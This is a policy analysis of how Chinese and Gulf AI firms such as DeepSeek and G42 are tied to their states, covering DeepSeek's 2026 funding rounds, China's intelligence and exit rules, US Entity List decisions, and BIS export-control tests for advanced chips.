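Liang Wenfeng, who made his fortune running a hedge fund, paid for DeepSeek himself until June 2026, when it first took outside investment. According to a source in Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026), Liang led that round, putting in around 20 billion yuan of his own money out of about 50 billion raised. There had been speculation that the state's semiconductor fund would lead it. *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the deal also required investors to put their capital into a limited partnership that Liang manages. Investors in a limited partnership normally share the gains and leave the decisions to the manager.

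State investors supplied 2 per cent of the money in DeepSeek's June funding round. In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), and their share rose to 27 per cent. The Information obtained these figures for *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, and 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays them. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan.

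Corporate registration records support part of this account. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities each contributing about 7.7 per cent of the October round, or roughly 8 billion yuan. The partnership that holds the new investors' money owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. If state investors supplied 27 per cent of that money, they own

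0.27 × 17.3 ≈ 4.7 per cent

of the company through it, and their small June investment adds a fraction of a point. The biggest outside investors, the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, are private.

DeepSeek is about 95 per cent private by shareholding, but the trend in the state's share matters more than its current size. Rising prices for Nvidia's best chips and fear of an AI bubble led DeepSeek to double its fundraising target partway through, and state institutions were among those able to invest that much. There is no public record of whether anyone pressed Liang to accept their money.

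The Chinese state can exert power over a private firm without owning it, as it has with Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share offering of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, days before trading was due to start. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position.

### Public money through private funds

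A guidance fund is an investment fund that a government starts with its own money to attract money from others. A ministry or city commits a sum, names the industries it wants to promote and picks a manager, which may be a private firm. The manager raises more from state companies, banks and private investors, then buys minority stakes in companies. Cities often ask for a local benefit in return, such as a new office or research centre.

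*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes layers of national funds, local investment vehicles, state companies and privately managed funds. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. A founder who wants Chinese venture capital will therefore find it hard to avoid public money, even when a private firm makes the investment.

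This also means the 27 per cent figure for DeepSeek could be too low. It counts only investors that are visibly state-owned, but venture and private-equity firms also invested, and some of their backers may be state bodies.

A national AI fund also put 1 billion yuan into each DeepSeek round, according to figures from The Information. That was nearly all the state money in the June round but under 1 per cent of the total raised in October. Most of the new state capital came from telecoms and financial companies that have their own commercial reasons to hold a stake in DeepSeek.

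### Golden shares and party committees

In China's version of the golden share, also called a special management share, a state fund buys about 1 per cent of the subsidiary that holds a company's operating licences and receives a board seat or a say over content. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. In January 2023 a fund under the internet regulator took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou.

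Company registers document both stakes. The rights attached to them are less public, and ByteDance says its arrangement concerns Chinese media licences and does not affect its business abroad. That is plausible to a point, since both stakes are in companies that distribute news and video. Yicai Global's account of the DeepSeek records lists ordinary investors and mentions no golden share. Golden shares seem to matter more for what a chatbot may publish in China than for how a laboratory trains its models.

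Party committees are far more common. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more full members work, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. Many state firms wrote the committee's precedence over the board into their charters, but a committee in a private company cannot claim that precedence. Its formal task there is to carry out party policy and see that the firm obeys the law.

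It is hard to establish what a party committee does inside an AI laboratory. Its existence proves that the party has a channel into the firm, but is weak evidence that anyone used that channel to decide which model to train or which customer to serve.

### Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

The law that foreign officials cite most often is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs their work faces a warning, up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution.

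On a broad reading, Article 7 requires any Chinese laboratory to hand over any model, data or engineer that an intelligence officer asks for. A narrower reading is based on the phrase "in accordance with the law" and on Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. On this reading, Article 7 states a general duty, and an agency needs a separate legal power to demand a particular thing.

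The narrower reading may fit the law's wording better, but it gives a company little protection. A laboratory that thought a request unlawful would have to say so to a security agency, in a country where courts answer to the party. Anthropic was able to fight the Pentagon in open court and win one of its two cases, but DeepSeek would be very unlikely to take the Ministry of State Security to court.

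There is no public case of an AI laboratory receiving an Article 7 request. This is weak evidence either way, because the law requires recipients to keep requests secret.

### Keeping people and models in China

During 2026 Beijing became much more active in controlling what leaves the country. State Council rules in force since 15 September let the authorities bar citizens who violate technology export regulations from leaving China, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Citizens who break the law abroad can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

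Reports of the more striking restrictions rely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had needed official approval to travel since early in the year. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that in late September officials had begun telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Bloomberg added that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule applied to every family.

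The published rules apply only to someone who has broken a regulation, but Bloomberg describes limits placed on people who have done nothing wrong, because of what they know. The report is credible because state-company executives and scientists in sensitive fields have long faced such limits. Extending them to the staff of private firms is new.

The sale of Manus seems to have increased the worry. Meta bought the Chinese-founded company for $2 billion, and Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the purchase, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

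In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. Days later a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the account explained that the controls would not apply to foreigners using Chinese models through websites and apps, but would cover transfers of the technology itself, for example to servers overseas.

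If the rules take effect in this form, a Chinese laboratory will need the government's cooperation to publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. Chinese laboratories have won users abroad mainly by releasing their models openly. Beijing would then be able to decide whom a private laboratory serves, and that control would meet the test for a state-linked firm regardless of who owns the laboratory's shares.

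### Huawei chips or Nvidia chips

Chinese officials also want laboratories to buy domestic chips, above all Huawei's Ascend line. The public part of this campaign is modest. In July 2025 the internet regulator announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors.

The remaining evidence comes from anonymous sources. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After persistent technical problems, the company reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei chips to run the finished model. A month later, the newspaper reported that the regulator had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

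If the account of DeepSeek's failed training run is right, the company followed officials' wishes for as long as it could, then switched to what worked. That fits its behaviour in October 2026, when it raised extra money partly because Nvidia's chips had become more expensive, which would not have mattered to a laboratory that had given up on Nvidia. But SMIC, the state-owned chip manufacturer, and the memory maker CXMT invested in the same round, so DeepSeek now has shareholders who would gain directly if it moved to Chinese hardware.

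### What Washington alleges about DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The evidence for the claims in the Taipei Times account (2025) is uneven.

The official pointed to more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army and bodies affiliated with the defence industry. Reuters could not independently verify the records. Even if they are genuine, they would not prove that DeepSeek knowingly helped the military, because the company publishes its models and an army unit can download one, or buy a product that contains one, without its knowledge. The official said DeepSeek's support went beyond open access and included technology services to military research institutions.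 If true, this would show that the company knowingly helped, but the official did not make the contracts public.

Another claim was that DeepSeek shares user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but the public evidence for this is indirect. American lawmakers had noted that DeepSeek's privacy disclosures pointed to infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which has since become one of its larger investors. A state telecoms company that carries an app's data and owns part of its developer has more opportunity to see that data, but this doesn't prove that it does.

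The official also alleged that DeepSeek had large volumes of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules bar from China, and had tried to get more through shell companies and rented data centres in Southeast Asia. The official declined to say whether those attempts had succeeded.

DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its chips or its privacy practices, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not comment. A year later, when Reuters reported that Washington had considered putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of overstretching national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). His reply did not address whether DeepSeek worked for the army.

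A letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, describes technical help that Nvidia gave DeepSeek in 2024. The letter concedes, according to the Reuters story on LexisNexis, that there was no public indication of military use at the time. Nvidia treated DeepSeek as an ordinary customer because it looked like one. If the State Department is right, a supplier's checks on a Chinese laboratory can miss military use.

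The claim of direct military support is plausible but unproven on the public record. Article 7 makes it easy to believe that DeepSeek would help if asked, but it is not evidence that anyone has asked.

### The Entity List and what followed

The United States has put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List. In October 2019 it listed the image-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and the speech company iFlytek over their alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The later listings of laboratories were made on military grounds. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies because, according to the Federal Register, they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. In March it added BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology for acquiring and trying to acquire American items, according to the copy of the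 rule at The Cipher Brief.

BAAI was listed for what it bought, which investigators can check, while Zhipu was listed for the nature of its research, a ground that could apply to almost any capable laboratory in China. Zhipu replied in a statement, reproduced by Geopolitechs, that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business.

The company was largely right about its business. Export rules already kept the most advanced Nvidia chips out of China, as TechCentral (2025) noted at the time, so the listing took less from Zhipu than it would have from a company in Abu Dhabi. In the deterrence comparison, Washington had already used most of L before it accused Zhipu of anything.

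Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026. GLM-5 activates about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. The usual approximation puts its training compute at 6.8 × 10^24 operations, almost twice the figure for Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B but below the European threshold. BAAI has also continued to publish models, including RoboBrain 2.0 for robotics and Emu3.5 for images and video.

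The listings may still have had an effect. Zhipu might have trained larger models with American suppliers, and MLex expected its listing to damage business confidence and foreign partnerships (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025). But being on the entity list did not stop Zhipu from going public in Hong Kong, where small investors applied for more than a thousand times the shares offered to them.

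The procedure also gives a laboratory little reason to drop its military work. The committee of US departments that runs the list adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, according to the Federal Register (2025).

DeepSeek, which faced the gravest allegations, was still not on the US Entity List in June 2026. Two people told Reuters that the committee had approved adding it the previous year, along with CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the Commerce Department had not published the decision. Sources in the report, carried in Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), attribute the delay to fear of worsening relations with Beijing. As of June, the United States had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. A Chinese laboratory's legal position in Washington can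 therefore depend as much on trade diplomacy as on its conduct.

### Arms of the state, or firms that bargain with it

Many American officials treat every Chinese laboratory as in effect part of the Chinese state. They have a good argument, because Beijing can compel a firm to cooperate in secret, restrict its best engineers' travel, veto its sale and decide who may invest in it. A company in that position can promise a foreign supplier that it will not help the army, but it cannot keep that promise if the army insists.

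Scholars of Chinese industrial policy such as Milhaupt and Zheng describe the relationship between the state and firms as closer to a bargain, and much of what happened in 2026 fits their account. Liang spent 20 billion yuan to keep control of DeepSeek, which suggests he did not believe the state already had it. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reported that the internet regulator was also checking DeepSeek and Moonshot over their suspected handling of user queries involving Anthropic's Claude. Officials also had to approve engineers' holidays, which suggests they were not sure of the engineers' loyalty.

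The sale of Manus supports both the view that Chinese AI founders act in their own interest and the view that the state controls them. The founders sold it to Meta, an American company, because the price was good, but the state then made Meta give it back.

The two accounts are compatible if they describe different decisions. Beijing has shown that it can block a sale or a share offering, and perhaps a trip abroad. There is much less evidence that it can make a private laboratory build something it otherwise would not, and the one reported attempt, to have DeepSeek train on Huawei chips, apparently failed for technical reasons. In ordinary business, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba probably respond to prices, customers and penalties much as American companies do. The exception is military and intelligence work, where a laboratory's own intentions matter little and a foreign regulator has no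 good way to find out whether the state has asked for such work.

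## How US export rules classify a state-linked firm

BIS classifies recipients of advanced chips by whether they are government agencies or state-owned corporations, where they and their ultimate parents have their headquarters, and who owns their shares. American exporters do not have to determine whether a state directs the customer, which is harder to look up. The tests can classify the same firm differently, and they leave out much of what makes a firm state-linked, such as who can dismiss its chief executive.

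### The UAE rule of July 2026

Until July 2026 the UAE was in Country Group D:4, which covers countries that concern Washington because of missile technology, and exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in the country. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a BIS rule published in the Federal Register that took effect on 10 July, moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, which also contains India, South Korea and many European states.

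BIS gave military and commercial reasons for the move, including the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, approached the White House directly after that war began. If so, he may have helped negotiate the rule that names G42.

Exporters can normally send chips to a country in A:5 without a licence. They can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission to ship other sensitive goods, such as satellite parts and thermal cameras, without applying each time. For the UAE, BIS limited both benefits to approved entities. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that STA is open only to entities on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR.

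| Recipient in the UAE | Chips without a licence | STA for other goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review licence applications favourably | No | n/a |
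| Other companies, state-owned or private | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | n/a |

The exemption depends on who receives and uses the chips. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) warns exporters that checking the purchaser is not enough, because the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that takes delivery) and every end user must be on the list. The purchaser doesn't have to be on it, so MGX could pay for chips that G42 receives and uses without anyone needing a licence.

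Approval does not override the controls in Part 744 of the EAR, which cover dangerous uses and named users, so G42 cannot use its status to pass chips to a company on the Entity List.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, objected to "inaccurate" commentary on the rule and argued that it would strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) says journalists described the goods as licence-free when the rule mostly widened access to licence exceptions, which carry conditions. The firm's account is right about satellites and military goods, but an approved entity needs no licence for chips.

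This matters because BIS attaches its conditions to licences. G42 has accepted security duties by other routes, but it imports chips under the July rule without a licence, so it has no licence terms to break. BIS's main leverage over G42 under this rule is its power to let the approval expire. BIS expects the whole change to save exporters only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single application can be very large. G42's first clearance covered 35,000 chips.

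### The army and the oil company

Status as a UAE government agency is enough to qualify for Nvidia's best chips without a licence. This covers the armed forces, and the supplement sets no limit on how many chips they may receive and no date by which they must reapply. The supplement excludes state-owned corporations, such as the oil company ADNOC, from this exemption, along with contractors and grantees of government agencies.

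BIS did not explain the difference. One likely reason is that Washington already has defence agreements with the UAE, which it named a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and can raise a breach directly with the government. State companies also do more business with foreign customers and suppliers than armies do. For example, e& signed a memorandum with Huawei. But foreign inspectors will find it harder to get into an army's data centre than a telecoms company's, so if the rule is meant to prevent diversion, it is most generous to the recipient that is hardest to check.

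The exclusion only prevents a state company from claiming the privileges of the ministry that owns it. It does not penalise state ownership, since a private Emirati company that is not on the list also needs a licence.

The rule does not define "government agencies" or "state-owned corporations", which makes some state-linked bodies hard to classify. The Technology Innovation Institute, which trains the Falcon models, belongs to a government research council. It can import chips freely if it counts as part of an agency, but needs a licence if it counts as a grantee. MBZUAI, the state-funded university, raises the same problem. Its trustees could argue that it is a public body, but a cautious exporter would probably treat it as a grantee.

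BIS named G42 individually, so nobody has to decide whether it is state-owned. That would be difficult because Mubadala's stake is undisclosed and Tahnoon is both an official and reportedly the controlling shareholder. But naming companies can leave it unclear which subsidiaries are covered. The American companies' approval covers all their subsidiaries, while G42's entry mentions only G42 Cloud Technology, with Core42 listed separately. Khazna, which builds and leases G42's data centres, is not listed. It can presumably house chips that Core42 receives and uses, but it would need its own approval or a licence to import chips for itself.

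Tahnoon's positions fall into three categories. A government office he runs as national security adviser would presumably be an agency and could receive chips indefinitely. G42 can receive them until April, and MGX has to apply for a licence. BIS put its promise to MGX in the preamble, which explains the rule but does not bind BIS as the regulation would. BIS can still refuse an application or attach conditions, so it has more control over a shipment to MGX than over one to the army.

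Any other Emirati company can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the defence and energy departments, which take part in reviewing ordinary licence applications. BIS will consider the compliance record of companies that want STA, as well as American security and foreign policy interests. None of these criteria is a test of ownership, so a state-owned company could in principle be approved on its record.

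### What "become U.S. companies" could mean

Under the regulation, the approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The preamble adds that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply through the advisory-opinion process to keep their status. That condition does not appear in the regulation itself.

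The preamble implies that G42 would keep its approval if it became American in March, but under the regulation the approval would still lapse unless BIS acted. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its preamble, so G42 would be taking a risk if it restructured without first getting a notice from BIS.

Staying Emirati would not necessarily cut G42 off. It could apply for an advisory opinion like any other company, and if it applied by the start of March and BIS kept to its timetable, it would get an answer before the deadline. But G42 would then depend on a new decision by the Secretary of Commerce and could not be sure of the result.

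BIS did not define "U.S. companies" in the rule. On the least demanding reading, a company would qualify by being incorporated in the United States. G42's owners could form a Delaware company and exchange their G42 shares for shares in it. This reading has some support in the EAR, which already treat an organisation formed under American law as a US person. The Delaware company would also be within reach of American prosecutors. But Tahnoon could remain chairman and controlling shareholder, and the Emirati state would have as much influence as before.

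The rule itself gives better support for a test based on where a company is headquartered, because BIS describes the eight favoured American companies as "U.S.-headquartered". On this reading, Peng Xiao and his senior managers might have to run G42 from an American city. They could do so without selling any shares, and the data centres would stay in Abu Dhabi.

An American majority would require a sale of shares, but outsiders cannot calculate how large a sale without knowing the present shareholdings. Owning most of the shares also doesn't always bring most of the votes. Suppose G42 had 100 million shares, and Americans bought 60 million with one vote each while the Emirati owners kept 40 million with ten votes each. The Americans would own 60 per cent of the company but have only 13 per cent of the votes (60 million of 460 million).

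If the phrase means American control, the buyers would need the power to choose the board and the chief executive. American investors now hold two of the seven board seats and would need four. Even with that change in ownership and appointments, Abu Dhabi would still supply G42's land and electricity and many of its customers, and Emirati law would still apply to its data centres. But Microsoft's data centres in the UAE are also subject to Emirati law, and BIS approved Microsoft without an end date. BIS seems willing to accept some exposure to the Emirati state if Americans make a company's decisions.

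G42 has been considering the more demanding options. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors. In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. According to TNW's account of that report, the options included an American majority shareholder and a new US vehicle, and nobody had made a final decision. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. By early December it had not announced a sale.

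A new American vehicle could mean anything from registering a company in Delaware to a real transfer of control. Both options were under discussion, which may mean that G42's executives also did not know how much Washington would require. The vagueness lets the Commerce Department press for more concessions. It also makes a 5-gigawatt campus harder to finance, because a lender cannot tell on what terms the chips will keep arriving after April.

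American ownership would bring G42 less security than TNW suggests when it argues that this is the only structure that does not need renewing. BIS issued the July rule without prior notice or public comment, as American export law allows, and could remove an American-owned G42 from the list in the same way. American owners would still change the deterrence comparison, because they would have other business in the United States to lose and would be harder for the Emirati treasury to compensate for a criminal conviction than for a fine.

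### Headquarters and ultimate parents

BIS classifies Chinese firms mainly by where they are headquartered. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, even if the chips are going to a third country. The same rule applies if the company's ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered there. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply these chips to a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia, just as it would to supply Tencent itself.

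This test treats state and private firms alike, so DeepSeek gets the same result as the publicly funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. That is a reasonable simplification, given how much power Beijing has over firms it does not own.

BIS introduced the headquarters test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and it took effect that November. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, and BIS moved the headquarters test for those chips into that requirement. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. This left room for doubt about whether exporters still needed a licence to supply those chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE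 Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the test continued to apply to a less powerful tier of controlled chips, so the doubt was limited to the most powerful ones.

On 31 May 2026, BIS wrote in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 licence requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023". But BIS also allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

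Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad had by then acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. If the requirement had applied all along, as BIS maintains, unlicensed sales to those subsidiaries broke the law. An exporter could reply that BIS had publicly said it was not enforcing the section of the regulations that contained the requirement. The episode shows that a clear test can fail when a government is unclear about whether it is enforcing the test.

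The test is also weak because a company can move its headquarters, as Manus did when it moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it. The May guidance doesn't define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent", so it's unclear how the test applies to a firm with its registered office in Singapore and most of its managers and engineers in Beijing. Identifying a firm's ultimate parent also doesn't show which government can direct the firm. Humain's ultimate parent is presumably PIF in Riyadh, and G42's is probably a company in Abu Dhabi. Neither city is in a D:5 country, so the test doesn't identify either firm as a risk, whatever its ties to China.

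Humain needs a licensed supplier because it is in Saudi Arabia. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia among the destinations that required a chip licence for any recipient because of their country group. The UAE rule did not change Saudi Arabia's treatment. In November 2026, BIS restored the licence requirements for the country groups behind the 2023 list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

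That November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also uses headquarters to favour American firms. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. If BIS read "U.S. companies" in the UAE rule the same way, G42 could qualify by moving its headquarters to the United States, even without an American majority.

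BIS has also begun to apply the parent test to the customers of data centres. Since January 2026 it has required applicants for certain chip licences to list their remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and remote users elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. In the November rule, which also restricts remote access, BIS goes further and tells data centres to investigate direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. But the licence requirement still depends on headquarters and ultimate parents, so a data centre might find that a Chinese state fund owns 30 per cent of a Singaporean customer and still not need a licence to serve it.

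### Half the shares

BIS has also written a rule based on percentages, but it is not in force. The Entity List traditionally covered only the parties it named. A listed company's legally distinct subsidiary could keep buying American goods, as Thompson Coburn's *Trump Administration Trade Alert* (2025) explains. The Treasury's sanctions office had long applied a stricter rule, which automatically extends sanctions to any company that sanctioned parties own at least half of.

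In September 2025 BIS adopted much the same approach in its *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, usually known as the affiliates rule. The rule applies the Entity List's restrictions to any company that is at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed entities. Their holdings are added together, so if one listed company owned 30 per cent of a data-centre firm and another owned 25 per cent, the combined 55 per cent would put the firm under the restrictions.

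Kharon, a company that sells data for checking business partners, had estimated that such a rule would immediately cover thousands of subsidiaries, few of which appeared on any government list. Exporters would have had to trace the owners of each customer themselves. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said at the time that the bureau was "closing the loopholes".

The loophole reopened on 10 November 2025, when BIS suspended the rule for a year in its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Shortly before the year was up, Kessler signed the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing. Until the suspension ends, exporters can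 apply the older standard to a listed company's subsidiaries. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again.

The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for advanced chips than for other goods. If Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, opened a subsidiary in Singapore, an exporter would need a licence to send advanced chips there even with the rule suspended, because the ultimate parent is in Beijing. For ordinary servers or laboratory equipment, the subsidiary's status could depend entirely on the affiliates rule. The two tests would also differ for a joint venture in Abu Dhabi that Zhipu and an Emirati company owned equally. The venture would have no obvious ultimate parent, but Zhipu's 50 per cent stake would be enough to bring it under the affiliates rule.

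Even if it were in force, the rule would do little to identify state-controlled firms. It adds up the shares held by listed entities, and a government that owns a company is not usually listed. An unlisted city fund could own all of a laboratory without bringing it under the rule. DeepSeek's new shareholders include SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since 2020. But the partnership that holds the October investors' money owns only 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, so the rule would not cover the company through that stake even if all those investors were listed.

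A fixed percentage also lets owners work out how much they need to sell to avoid the rule. A listed company that owns exactly half of a subsidiary could free it from the automatic restriction by transferring 1 per cent to a friendly fund. G42's transfer of its Chinese holdings to Lunate showed how little such a sale can change. According to Kharon, the affiliates rule also pushes exporters to look for risks below the 50 per cent mark, but that would help only if they could find out who controls the fund.

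The Commerce Department has used a broader test for technology coming into the United States. Its rule on *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* covers suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, and those under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. This is close to the definition of a state-linked firm, and it covers DeepSeek regardless of who owns its shares. It would not cover G42 or Humain, because the department does not count the UAE or Saudi Arabia as a foreign adversary. An exporter would also struggle to apply the test to a shipment. It can look up a customer's address or shareholders, but it would often need intelligence that only officials have to judge whether a foreign government directs the customer.

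## What the United States required before selling the chips

An exporter can look up where a customer has its headquarters, but it can't be sure the customer will keep a promise about who uses the chips. Since 2023, American officials have tried to address this by attaching conditions to sales in the Gulf. The conditions have applied to different parties at different times, and the US government has published very few of them.

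The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the controls to other countries, including the UAE, because officials feared that China would get the chips through intermediaries, as Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein recount in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The new licence requirement was public and binding on exporters, but it did not specify what security a Gulf buyer needed to get a licence.

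### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft and G42 first set out detailed requirements in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between two companies. Microsoft (2024) called it binding and the first of its kind, and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

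Microsoft and G42 have not released the text of their agreement. Chavez (2025) pieced together the main terms from public statements and press reports in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. G42 must obey American export law, check its customers' identities and turn away Chinese entities. A joint committee of the two companies is meant to review compliance every quarter. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", a separate area inside a data centre that would isolate the chips and its model weights.

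If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. This keeps the dispute out of the courts of the UAE, whose national security adviser chairs G42. But Abu Dhabi could easily cover a penalty, and Microsoft, which is spending $15.2 billion in the UAE, has commercial reasons to avoid a dispute. The right to audit matters more than the penalty, because Microsoft cannot bring a case over a breach it doesn't know about. How far it can examine G42's records and machines between committee meetings depends on the unpublished clauses.

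BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that G42 had worked out a deal with Washington to end any cooperation with China before Microsoft invested. Chavez treats G42's removal of Huawei equipment and its sale of Chinese shares as voluntary steps that went beyond the assurance agreement. Both accounts can be right, since G42 could have promised American officials something that it left out of its contract with Microsoft. Microsoft could not then take G42 to arbitration for breaking that promise.

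In September 2024, Microsoft reported in *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* that both governments were supporting and overseeing the work. The same month, the United States approved exports of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE. According to Chavez, Microsoft runs its Azure cloud there as an enclave inside G42's data centre, with restrictions on who may use it. Axios reported in December that the licence required Microsoft to keep out people from D:5 countries.

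That condition bound Microsoft, which American courts can reach much more easily than they can reach G42. By late 2025 Microsoft had accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE under Biden-era licences, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). But Chavez concludes that neither the agreement nor the licence appears to cover G42 projects that use other companies' technology, or some that use Microsoft's technology but that Microsoft does not operate.

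### Pre-approved data centres and national quotas

The Biden administration also tried to write general rules. In autumn 2024 it opened the Validated End User programme, an existing BIS scheme for trusted foreign buyers, to data centres. An operator could volunteer for a review of its security and compliance. If it passed, exporters could send it chips without applying for a licence each time. The published rules placed the main duties on the operator. A year later, Chavez knew of no public report that any of the four large Gulf projects in the study had obtained the status.

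The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added quotas that allocated chips to countries for 2025 to 2027. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for three of its paragraphs, according to PRIA's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*.

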